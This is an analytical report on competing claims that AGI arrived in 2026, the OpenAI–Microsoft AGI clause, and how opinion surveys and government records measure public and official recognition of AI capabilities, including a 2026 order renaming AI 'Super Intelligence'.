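Whether AGI had arrived was once a question with financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The companies therefore needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. According to documents that The Information reported in 2024, a 2023 agreement set the threshold at the point when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. That threshold can be measured financially, but it has little to do with intelligence, since a profitable narrow product might meet it and a brilliant system that lost money would not.

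In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering its models through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI. Revenue sharing would also continue until the panel had verified the claim, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, which explains why they would want outsiders to decide.

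That arrangement appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that he thought so too. The inference is sound, but it is based on the companies' summaries, not the contract itself. Even under the October terms, the panel would have had nothing to verify in September, because OpenAI made no formal declaration about Astra.

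### How the verdicts differ

| Method | What would settle it | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tasks, with a vote of three in a dispute | No verdict; question open in late October 2026 |
| Metaculus, first general | Harder criteria, including a two-hour Turing test | No verdict; median forecast November 2030 |
| Levels of AGI | Comparison with skilled adults over many tasks | Arguably yes at a low level; no agreed rating |
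| Cognitive score | Parity with a well-educated adult in ten domains | No score in the 2025 study; GPT-5 failed |
| Expert vote | A majority of the panel | No verdict from individual statements |
| October 2025 contract | OpenAI's declaration and a panel's verification | No declaration; clause apparently gone |

None of these methods justifies calling Astra AGI without qualification. Only Levels of AGI supports a qualified yes, because it includes a category for systems that are general but not very capable. The 2025 cognitive score has the strictest requirement for even performance across abilities. A system could pass the Metaculus checklist despite serious weaknesses in areas the checklist doesn't cover.

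### The claims of autumn 2026

Brockman made the most careful claim of the autumn, telling Stratechery that the model that crosses most people's threshold for general AI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. He emphasised computer use. Earlier systems needed a purpose-built connection to each piece of software, and many programs offer none. A model that can operate a screen, keyboard and mouse could in principle use any program that an office worker uses. This is a good reason to think Astra can attempt a much wider range of work, but weaker evidence that it does the work well. By OpenAI's own figures, it failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

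Jensen Huang declared without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang gave the number of Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used for training but did not define AGI. According to Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

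AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general AI. These include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, which involves making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. Astra's scores ranged from 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Astra had not been directly tested on several of the proposed abilities.

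OpenAI attributed its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalise and verify the result. In public arguments, people often cite the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI, mistakenly crediting Astra with the other model's work. Metaculus's "unified" rule is meant to prevent a similar error.

After Alpöge produced the Riemann proof with an internal version of Claude, Elon Musk wrote on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. Metaculus forecasters had expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, but Musk announced it while their question about weakly general AI was, at last report, still open.

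Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has enough raw intelligence for nearly every other major field, because he considers the hypothesis harder than the intellectual problems in those fields. He says the system would still need specialised knowledge, context and practical know-how (Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). The argument works only if problems that are harder for people are generally also harder for machines. It also depends on know-how being a minor addition, but know-how may be most of a surgeon's or manager's job.

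Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the assumption about difficulty in a reply to Musk. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself in all conditions, despite billions of hours of training data. He added that robots still cannot do what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. NDTV (2026) reported some of the responses. One user pointed out that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying customers and, in that user's view, drive better than people.

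LeCun's examples refute the claim that AI exceeds people at everything. They are weaker against a definition of superintelligence that covers only intellectual fields, since driving and handling objects fall partly outside it. His point about training data is harder to dismiss. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do from far less reading. But this requirement concerns how a system acquires its abilities, so someone who cares only about what it can do may reasonably ignore it.

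Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, left physical work out of his definition of general AI. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He answered "almost", and called it "Jagged AGI", meaning its abilities are very uneven. He asked the model to find an open question in his field and write a paper about it. The model estimated that company registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick spent less than an hour on work he thought would have taken months. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding analysis and never cut any. It also did not preregister the study, although he had asked it to. No human had fully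 checked the results.

When he asked for a course based on a famously hard literature class, the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game. The model fixed such problems in minutes, but he had to point them out first. His trials were informal and only one user judged the results, but they show a weakness that a benchmark with right answers would tend to miss.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that general AI had already arrived, and their case does not depend on this progress. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete" because predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He accepts that people are different, since patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, released in 2023,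 a score of zero in four of their ten cognitive domains. They measure how many human abilities a model has, while Agüera y Arcas considers the variety of things a person can usefully ask it to do. Both are reasonable meanings of "general", and further tests of GPT-4 would not settle which is right.

### Who gains, and who still needs the word

Companies that sell AI or the equipment it runs on have the clearest interest in declaring that general AI has arrived. According to The Next Web, Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its customers. Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on the way, and TechSpot (2026) thought he sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explained why the market did not care. Wang spoke of superintelligence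 while Meta's models trailed its rivals'. AI companies also write many of the definitions of general AI, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that each may come to reflect the strengths of its author's product.

People can also benefit from denying that AGI has arrived. Microsoft stood to lose exclusive rights if AGI arrived while the old contract was in force. Marcus has a bet that depends on his ten tasks, and researchers who want funding for other approaches have reason to emphasise what language models lack. Saying that AGI is not here yet but will be soon can serve a purpose too. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. These interests are a reason to ask what a claim is based on, though they don't make it false. Brockman, Wang and LeCun gave their grounds, but Huang and Musk mostly did not.

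The term AGI is still somewhat useful to forecasters who attach fixed rules to it and to researchers describing a long-term aim, but even these uses have critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human abilities are specialised, so matching them would not make a machine general, and proposes adaptability as a better goal. Altman, whose company has AGI in its mission statement, recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) keeps the term but breaks it into separate cognitive abilities, partly because policymakers cannot govern well without knowing how far AI has progressed.

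For most decisions, a narrower question is more useful than whether general AI has arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, tried to define AGI by a profit figure and then by a panel's judgment, but ended up with calendar dates and a cap on payments. Even if Astra were called AGI, a hospital that wants it to fill in forms would still need to know how often it gets them wrong, whether staff would catch the errors and who is liable for the ones they miss.

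## Finding out what the public thinks AI can do

A panel of experts can vote on whether AGI exists, but researchers have to rely on surveys to find out what the public thinks. Most survey questions about AI concern how people feel about it or how much they use it. To measure whether people recognise what AI can do, pollsters have to ask whether it can do a specific task now, and someone has to know the correct answer to judge the responses against.

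### Worry, trust and use

*VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts opinions about AI along three dimensions. Valence is whether someone thinks AI is good or bad, effectiveness is how well they think it works, and trajectory is how fast they expect it to improve, spread and affect society. Utopian and apocalyptic writing about AI differ in valence, but both describe AI as powerful and improving quickly. Two people who disagree about whether AI will be good for society may therefore have the same opinion of what it can do.

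Recognition concerns how effective people think AI is, and worry is a poor guide to that. One person may fear AI because it could do her job, and another because he thinks it gives patients bad advice. Opinions about the pace of AI progress are also a poor guide. In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 65 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. They presumably believed that it was advancing, but they could have had very different ideas of what it could already do. The polls of autumn 2026 on slowing AI down and on its dangers have the same limitation.

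Trust is closer to recognition but still differs from it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans used AI for research, while only 21 per cent trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. These findings can be consistent, since people often consult a source they intend to check, although one of the university's computer scientists called them a contradiction. Trust also depends on whether people think a machine should do the job at all. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 US citizens that ended on 2 April, 47 per cent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23 per cent trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. Some of the rest may think AI would reason well about ethics but still want a person to decide.

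About half of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026), a US research organisation. Heavy use doesn't guarantee that people recognise what AI can do, and someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have read about AI's results in mathematics. People also use AI without noticing it, for instance in navigation apps. The trend in use is slightly uncertain because Pew changed its question in 2026, having previously asked whether people had ever used a chatbot.

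### Four kinds of question

The simplest questions are about awareness. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. In it, 48 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022. But the figure was already 47 per cent in 2025, and AI improved a great deal between the last two surveys. Pew also dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, which makes the change from 2025 harder to interpret. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose more, from 28 per cent in August 2024 to 44 per cent. None of these figures shows what people had heard or what they concluded from it.

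Self-rated knowledge has the same weakness. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that 68 per cent said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 53 per cent said they knew which types of products and services use it.

Asking about specific tasks is the most direct way to test whether people recognise what AI can do. A pollster can ask whether AI can translate a contract or drive a taxi, then compare the answers with test results. The question has to specify how well AI must do the task, because "can AI translate?" could refer to a rough translation of a menu or a publishable translation of a novel.

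A pollster can also ask when people expect AI to do a particular task. If AI has already done it, the answers are useful evidence of recognition, since anybody who answers "2035" has evidently not noticed. To measure this, the options must include "it already has". The question is much weaker if the answer is only "at some point in the future", with no date, because a person who expects it next year and one who expects it in 2300 can both choose that answer.

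Comparisons with people are easy to understand, but the answers depend on what respondents think of those people. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a poll of 1,110 US citizens from 16 to 20 July 2026. Respondents split over whether AI can think better than the average person, with 33 per cent saying better, 29 per cent worse and 25 per cent about the same. They split almost evenly over college professors too. Yet 52 per cent said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and only 19 per cent said worse, and the result for Joe Biden was almost the same. The answers about public figures reflect politics more than views of AI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rank AI above Trump, while Republicans were more likely to rank it above most of the other public figures on the list.

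### Who answers, and what they have in mind

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random instead of volunteering. YouGov draws its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys, then weights them to match the adult population on age, education, past vote and other characteristics. Weighting can correct for having too few pensioners, but not for differences between pensioners who join online panels and those who don't, which may be large on a question about AI. The problem is worse in some international surveys. Stanford HAI warns that respondents in Nigeria to one online workplace survey were disproportionately urban and educated, so the results may overstate how much the wider workforce encounters AI.

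Weighting also makes a sample less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. The first wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two-wave survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had 1,330 respondents and a reported design effect of 1.68. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance of the results. Dividing 1,330 by 1.68 gives about 790, so the wave is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. Its margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a simple random sample of 1,330.

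Researchers can't estimate what the public thinks from a sample gathered through their own contacts. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, whom they found through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap survey responses. About 74 per cent of the public group believed strongly that AI models cannot be creative, against 32 per cent of the practitioners. The gap is wide, but the percentages describe only those 288 people. There is also no agreed test of creativity, so neither group can be shown to be wrong.

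Surveys of whether people recognise an AI capability need a "not sure" option. Someone who doesn't know whether AI can write software has neither recognised nor denied that it can. Without the option, most such people will choose an answer anyway, which changes the results. Small differences in procedure also matter. Under the rules in Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026), a telephone respondent who says "I don't know" to a question without that option is recorded as "no answer", while an online respondent with the same doubt has to skip the question or choose one of the answers offered.

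Pollsters can fairly easily reduce the effects of how a question is presented. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults, put the items of a long question in random order and reversed the response options for half the sample. This keeps people who tend to choose whatever comes first from pushing the total in one direction.

It is harder to make sure that everyone is judging the same technology. Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand. Smaller shares mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* (8 per cent), images and videos (7 per cent), generative AI or large language models (6 per cent) and search engines (3 per cent). If a pollster asks such a group whether "AI" can diagnose an illness, some will be judging ChatGPT,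 while others will be judging a film robot or the summary above their search results.

Before asking thermostat owners about their devices, Pew Research Center (2026) helpfully explained that some thermostats use AI to do things like learn heating and cooling patterns. Researchers who survey the public about AI capability could likewise explain whether they mean the best system anyone has tested or the tools respondents can use themselves. Otherwise, someone may answer "no" because the free app on her phone can't do something that the best available system can.

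### What Americans believed AI could do

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the closest thing to a survey of recognised capabilities. From 8 to 11 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 US citizens how capable AI was "now" at ten tasks, compared with people who do them professionally, and how capable it would be a decade later. The table combines "much better", "somewhat better" and "about equal" as "at least equal".

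| Task | At least equal now | Worse now | Not sure (now) | At least equal in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 65% | 22% | 12% | 76% |
| Creating software | 53% | 27% | 20% | 64% |
| Creating visual art | 44% | 42% | 14% | 52% |
| Conducting scientific research | 44% | 39% | 17% | 56% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 41% | 43% | 17% | 55% |
| Writing news articles | 38% | 46% | 14% | 51% |
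| Providing customer service | 37% | 50% | 12% | 46% |
| Writing TV scripts | 33% | 48% | 18% | 45% |
| Driving cars | 31% | 54% | 14% | 46% |
| Conducting therapy | 25% | 58% | 17% | 35% |

Respondents clearly distinguished between tasks, which is a reason to ask about each one rather than about "AI" in general. They also expected little change. For every task, the share who thought AI would at least equal professionals in ten years was only 8 to 15 percentage points higher than the share who thought it already did. The small gap may partly reflect the order of the questions, because YouGov asked about the future first and some people may have anchored their second answer on their first.

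The poll can't show how many of these people were wrong. "People who do these things professionally" could mean a newly qualified translator or a famous one, and YouGov did not say how to judge whether AI equalled them. Driving is the easiest case to check. Morris cites evidence from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, that its cars have a better safety record than human drivers. The 54 per cent of respondents who put AI below professional drivers may therefore have underestimated it, although the evidence comes from the company and professionals may be safer than drivers in general. Waymo's cars also operate only in selected cities, so respondents who were thinking of a snowy mountain road had reason to rate AI lower.

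Polls can also measure beliefs about AI's capability indirectly, by asking people whether they can detect its output. People who say they can always spot AI-written text are implying that AI can't yet imitate a person well. In the August 2025 poll, 33 per cent thought they could always or usually tell human-written text from AI-written text, 34 per cent said sometimes, 19 per cent said rarely or never, and 14 per cent weren't sure. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, five months earlier, interrogators had usually mistaken GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt for the person. The 33 per cent were therefore probably overconfident, at least about chats of that kind, though they might still have been able to spot clumsy AI-written product reviews.

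US adults are more confident in their own ability to identify AI-generated content than in other people's. YouGov (2025) found in October that 54 per cent were very or somewhat confident that they could tell whether people or AI had produced online content, but only 21 per cent were confident that others could. In the same survey, 56 per cent said they had believed something was real when AI had made it. Pew Research Center has reported that 53 per cent of Americans were not confident they could tell the difference, compared with 36 per cent in the YouGov survey. The two organisations used different samples and wording, and YouGov let respondents say "not sure", so the gap is not evidence of a trend.

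YouGov's poll of July 2026 is more recent but less specific. In it, 44 per cent said AI was better than people at questions that require factual knowledge, and 18 per cent said it was worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, and for creativity 25 and 37. In all three areas, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to rank it above humans. This could mean that people learn what AI can do by using it, or that people who already think well of AI use it more.

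These polls give a reasonable picture of American opinion at two dates, but they can't show whether recognition of AI's abilities has changed, because the questions differed. In 2025 YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at particular tasks, and in 2026 with people in general at broad kinds of thinking. The long-running series measure awareness, use and sentiment. These major sources include no good, repeated survey of whether a representative sample thinks AI can do specific things it has demonstrably done.

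### The gap between experts and the public

The best-known comparison of experts and the public is from 2024, when Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August and 1,013 AI experts from 14 August to 31 October. Pew defined experts as US residents who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and who said their work related to AI. According to Stanford HAI's summary, 73 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, against 23 per cent of the public. The figures were 69 and 21 per cent for the economy, and 84 and 44 per cent for medical care.

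These questions are about whether people expect AI's effects to be good or bad, so the public's pessimism doesn't show that it underestimates what AI can do. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39 per cent of the experts, and a person who expects AI to replace workers must think it can do much of their work. On that measure, the public may have rated AI's abilities at least as highly as the experts did.

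Forecasts are better evidence that experts and the public hold different beliefs about AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions about AI progress to its expert panel and to members of the public. According to Stanford HAI, the two groups agreed in 9 per cent of the forecasts about capabilities, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. The public therefore expected slower progress than the experts in about 65 per cent of all these forecasts and faster progress in about 26 per cent.

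The gap between public and expert forecasts depends on the question. The public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist 10 per cent of US work hours by 2030, while the experts forecast 18 per cent, nearly twice as much. Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the experts' forecast as 80 per cent, but this is almost certainly a misprint, since the chapter itself gives 18 per cent and a gap of 8.2 points.

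On FrontierMath, the experts' median forecast for 2030 was 25 points above the public's. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the public's median was at most 75. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier in September 2026, more than three years before the forecast date. Unless the forecasters were asked about a very different set of problems, the public underestimated AI's progress by more than 20 points.

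However, the public gave a higher probability than the experts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so Claude's proof makes the public's forecast look better for now, even though a mathematician guided it. The public may have given a higher probability only because they knew less than the experts about how hard the problems are. Still, if the experts' answers had been used to grade the public's, this forecast would have been marked wrong, so test results are a better standard than expert opinion.

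### Two majorities that are hard to reconcile

A YouGov survey run with Yahoo illustrates how little one percentage can establish. From 23 to 27 October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". Respondents could choose very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely or not likely at all, with no "not sure" option.

| Prediction about AI | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
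|---|---|---|---|
| It will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| It will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| It will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| It will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| It will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

Of the respondents, 61 per cent thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it would probably become too advanced to control. At least 24 per cent must have thought both. Even if all of the 39 per cent who did not accept the first prediction accepted the second, another 24 per cent would be needed to reach 63. In general, when two groups' percentages add up to more than 100, the smallest possible overlap is the amount above 100.

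The calculation requires both percentages to have the same base. The bases are nearly the same, with a weighted 1,758 answers for one prediction and 1,762 for the other. Skipped answers and rounding could together lower the minimum overlap to about 22 per cent, and the true overlap could be as high as 61 per cent. YouGov would have to count the people who gave both answers to find the true figure, because its published tables break the answers down only by characteristics such as age, party and income.

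So at least a fifth of respondents accepted two predictions that seem to conflict, but they may not have contradicted themselves. People can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, such as a computer virus, although the phrase "intellectually advanced" makes that reading a little strained. Respondents might also call anything with a 40 per cent chance "somewhat likely", and two incompatible events can each have that chance. Only 22 and 25 per cent of respondents chose "very likely" for the two predictions, so possibly nobody thought both were very likely.

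Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. Majorities agreed with all five predictions, including that AI would cure cancer and that it would destroy humanity. The lack of a "not sure" option may have increased agreement. When YouGov asked in the same survey whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, it offered "not sure" and "equally positive and negative" as options, and only 47 per cent chose "mostly negative". At least 6 per cent of respondents therefore thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative.

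The overlap also does not prove that people keep changing their minds. YouGov would have to ask the same people again some weeks later to show that. But the example does show that neither majority should be quoted alone as the public's settled belief. The Android Central column *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) comes close to quoting one that way. It opens by reporting that most Americans think AI will surpass the ability of ordinary people, then a few lines later reports that 61 per cent thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence.

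When majorities agree with two seemingly opposed statements, their answers often don't conflict. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent said it would have valuable ones. At least 21 per cent must have said both, which is reasonable because a technology can do both. This minimum overlap can be calculated from the percentages, but judging whether the answers conflict requires checking how the questions were worded.

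Pollsters can check for automatic agreement by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, in this case that AI will eventually surpass human intelligence. If most people in each half agree with the statement they were given, the question measures their tendency to agree. In the same survey, YouGov split the sample at random for a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House, but not for the predictions about AI. One half also read a quotation from Trump in favour of the work, and approval was 26 per cent in both halves.

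### A better measure

A survey of what the public thinks AI can do should begin with a list of tasks on which testers have already measured AI's performance. The list should include some tasks that AI can do and some that it can't yet do, so that the survey can detect both overestimates and underestimates.

| Question | Evidence in late 2026 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has an AI system passed for human more often than a real person in five-minute typed chats? | GPT-4.5 did so with a persona prompt | Yes |
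| Has AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics? | Proof checkers certified the result; a mathematician chose the approach | Yes |
| Can people in some cities hire a taxi that has no human driver? | Waymo offers this service | Yes |
| Has AI completed at least nine in ten tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer? | Astra completed 72.6% at launch, by OpenAI's figures | No, at that date |
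| Can any car drive itself in all conditions? | No car on sale or in service does | No |

Each question needs an operational criterion, just as a benchmark does. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness, so a question about it would have to state the conditions in plain words, and it may be better to omit the question. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen should also stay off the list until someone has tested a current system on it.

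Respondents would choose between "yes", "no" and "not sure", and the pollster would calculate two error rates:

- underestimates: the number of "no" answers to questions where the right answer is yes, divided by the number of such questions;
- overestimates: the number of "yes" answers to questions where the right answer is no, divided by the number of those questions.

A single accuracy score would hide whether people overestimate or underestimate AI. Suppose the list has ten questions about things AI can do and ten about things it can't. An enthusiast who answers "yes" to everything and a sceptic who answers "no" to everything would each get ten right. The enthusiast has an overestimate rate of 100 per cent and an underestimate rate of zero, and the sceptic has the reverse. If the public were split evenly between the two, averaging their errors would make it look balanced. The pollster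 should also report "not sure" answers separately, because people who don't know need information, which people who are confidently wrong may resist.

The rest of the design can follow existing surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its core AI questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with 1,330 and 1,320 respondents, and published the two sets of answers together. With two separate samples of that quality, a change in any one answer would have to be about five percentage points to be clearly more than sampling error. Asking the same people each time would detect smaller changes and show who had changed their minds. But people may learn from being surveyed, because a respondent who hears about the Riemann proof in March may look it up before July. Including a fresh group in each wave would show how much of the improvement came from taking part.

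Pollsters also need to check the answer key before each wave, because a correct "no" in March may be wrong by July. They should keep the old questions when they add new ones, and compare only the same questions over time. Overall error rates depend heavily on who writes the list of tasks. Ten recent successes in mathematics would make the public look far behind, while ten household chores that robots still can't do might make it look gullible. If pollsters published the result for every task, with the evidence for the right answer, readers could see which kind of list was used.

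## How policymakers recognise a change and when they act

Few surveys ask legislators or civil servants what AI can do. Researchers mostly infer what officials recognise from government records such as debate transcripts, witness lists, statutes and budgets. These records are decent evidence of how much attention AI gets but weaker evidence of whether officials understand its capabilities, since a legislature can regulate chatbots without any member knowing what the best ones can do.

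### Measures of official recognition

Most of the available counts come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition of the same review.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) |
| AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress | 171 (2023) | 221 (2024); 4 passed |
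| AI-related laws passed by US states | 49 (2023) | 150 (2025) |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 (2022) | 102 (2025) |
| AI-related US federal regulations | 1 (2016) | 58 (2025) |
| US federal spending on AI contracts, grants and similar agreements | $4.9 billion (2023) | $5.9 billion (2024) |

According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, mentions of AI in legislatures have grown more than ninefold since 2016. The count is rough, since praise for a local AI company counts the same as a warning about AI-designed weapons. It also averages only about 25 mentions per country a year, which one long debate could exceed, so the unit is presumably a sitting or a document rather than each use of the words. The 2026 edition has no section on mentions, so the series has no figure for 2025.

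Hearings are a better sign of interest because committees have limited time and must choose whom to call. The number of witnesses rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between the Congress that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 to 37 per cent, while the academic share fell from 26 to 15 per cent and the government share from 35 to 10 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. Companies test their own models first, so their staff may be the earliest to know what a new model can do, but they also have the most to gain from how Congress understands it.

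Counts of AI laws depend heavily on the definition used. The 2025 edition searched legislation in 114 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and counted 27 laws in the United States and 20 in Russia since 2016. The 2026 edition used another organisation's data on the G20 countries. It counted 25 in the United States, despite covering an extra year, and described Russia as having passed very few, if any. Because the method changed, the lower figures are not evidence that either country repealed laws.

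A keyword search also gives every law the same weight. One of the state laws that Stanford HAI profiles is a $1.26 billion Massachusetts act on information technology, of which $25 million is for AI. It counts the same as Colorado's much broader 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination. A law that has passed may also not yet apply. In 2025, Colorado postponed its act's key compliance dates to the middle of 2026.

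The count of federal AI regulations includes measures that remove duties as well as measures that add them, so a higher count does not necessarily mean tighter control. The 2025 total of 58 includes a presidential order to suspend or rescind actions taken under the previous administration's AI safety order, and another that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Budgets are better evidence of what officials want from AI than of what they think it can do. In 2024 the US Department of Defense accounted for 74 per cent of federal AI spending through contracts and similar agreements, while most grant money came from the health department and the National Science Foundation. A large research grant may mean that officials think the technology doesn't work yet. European figures may overstate spending, because many record the maximum value of a contract, which the buyer may never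 spend.

Asking officials directly would avoid some of these faults. Sophia Hatz and colleagues asked local US policymakers about AI in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, and many said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The questions concerned AI's effects and regulation, so the answers do not show which capabilities the officials had recognised.

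Policymakers' recognition that AI is moving fast does not by itself produce a law. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, a column in The Contrarian, quotes two Democratic senators who accept that AI is moving fast. Ruben Gallego said that Congress, as it is set up, cannot match AI's speed, and Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier. The column, whose author works at the FrameWorks Institute, objects that talk like this makes regulation seem hopeless before anybody has tried it.

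### A new official word for AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also describes the order as replacing the term. The order applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, but agencies do not have to change existing regulations or contracts.

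Donald Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" applies the term to everything US law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so a program that predicts which taxpayers will file late now counts as superintelligent in federal correspondence. The order could still pass for the strongest official recognition of an AI milestone so far, because it describes current systems as far exceeding what people envisioned when the field got its name (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The government adopted the term before it had a separate criterion for it, and the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the new capabilities.

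Trump's stated reason for the name change, which he gave to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times attributes the change to AI's worsening public image. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* reports that before settling on the name, he asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 per cent of the more than 50,000 who responded preferred "super". Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, objected that the new term already has a much narrower meaning in the technology industry.

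The order is poor evidence that the government has recognised superintelligence, and it will make recognition harder to measure. A researcher who searches new federal documents for "artificial intelligence" will find far fewer of them, though officials may be discussing the technology more than ever. Adding "super intelligence" to the search will return documents about renamed tax software alongside proposals to ban machines that could outthink everyone.

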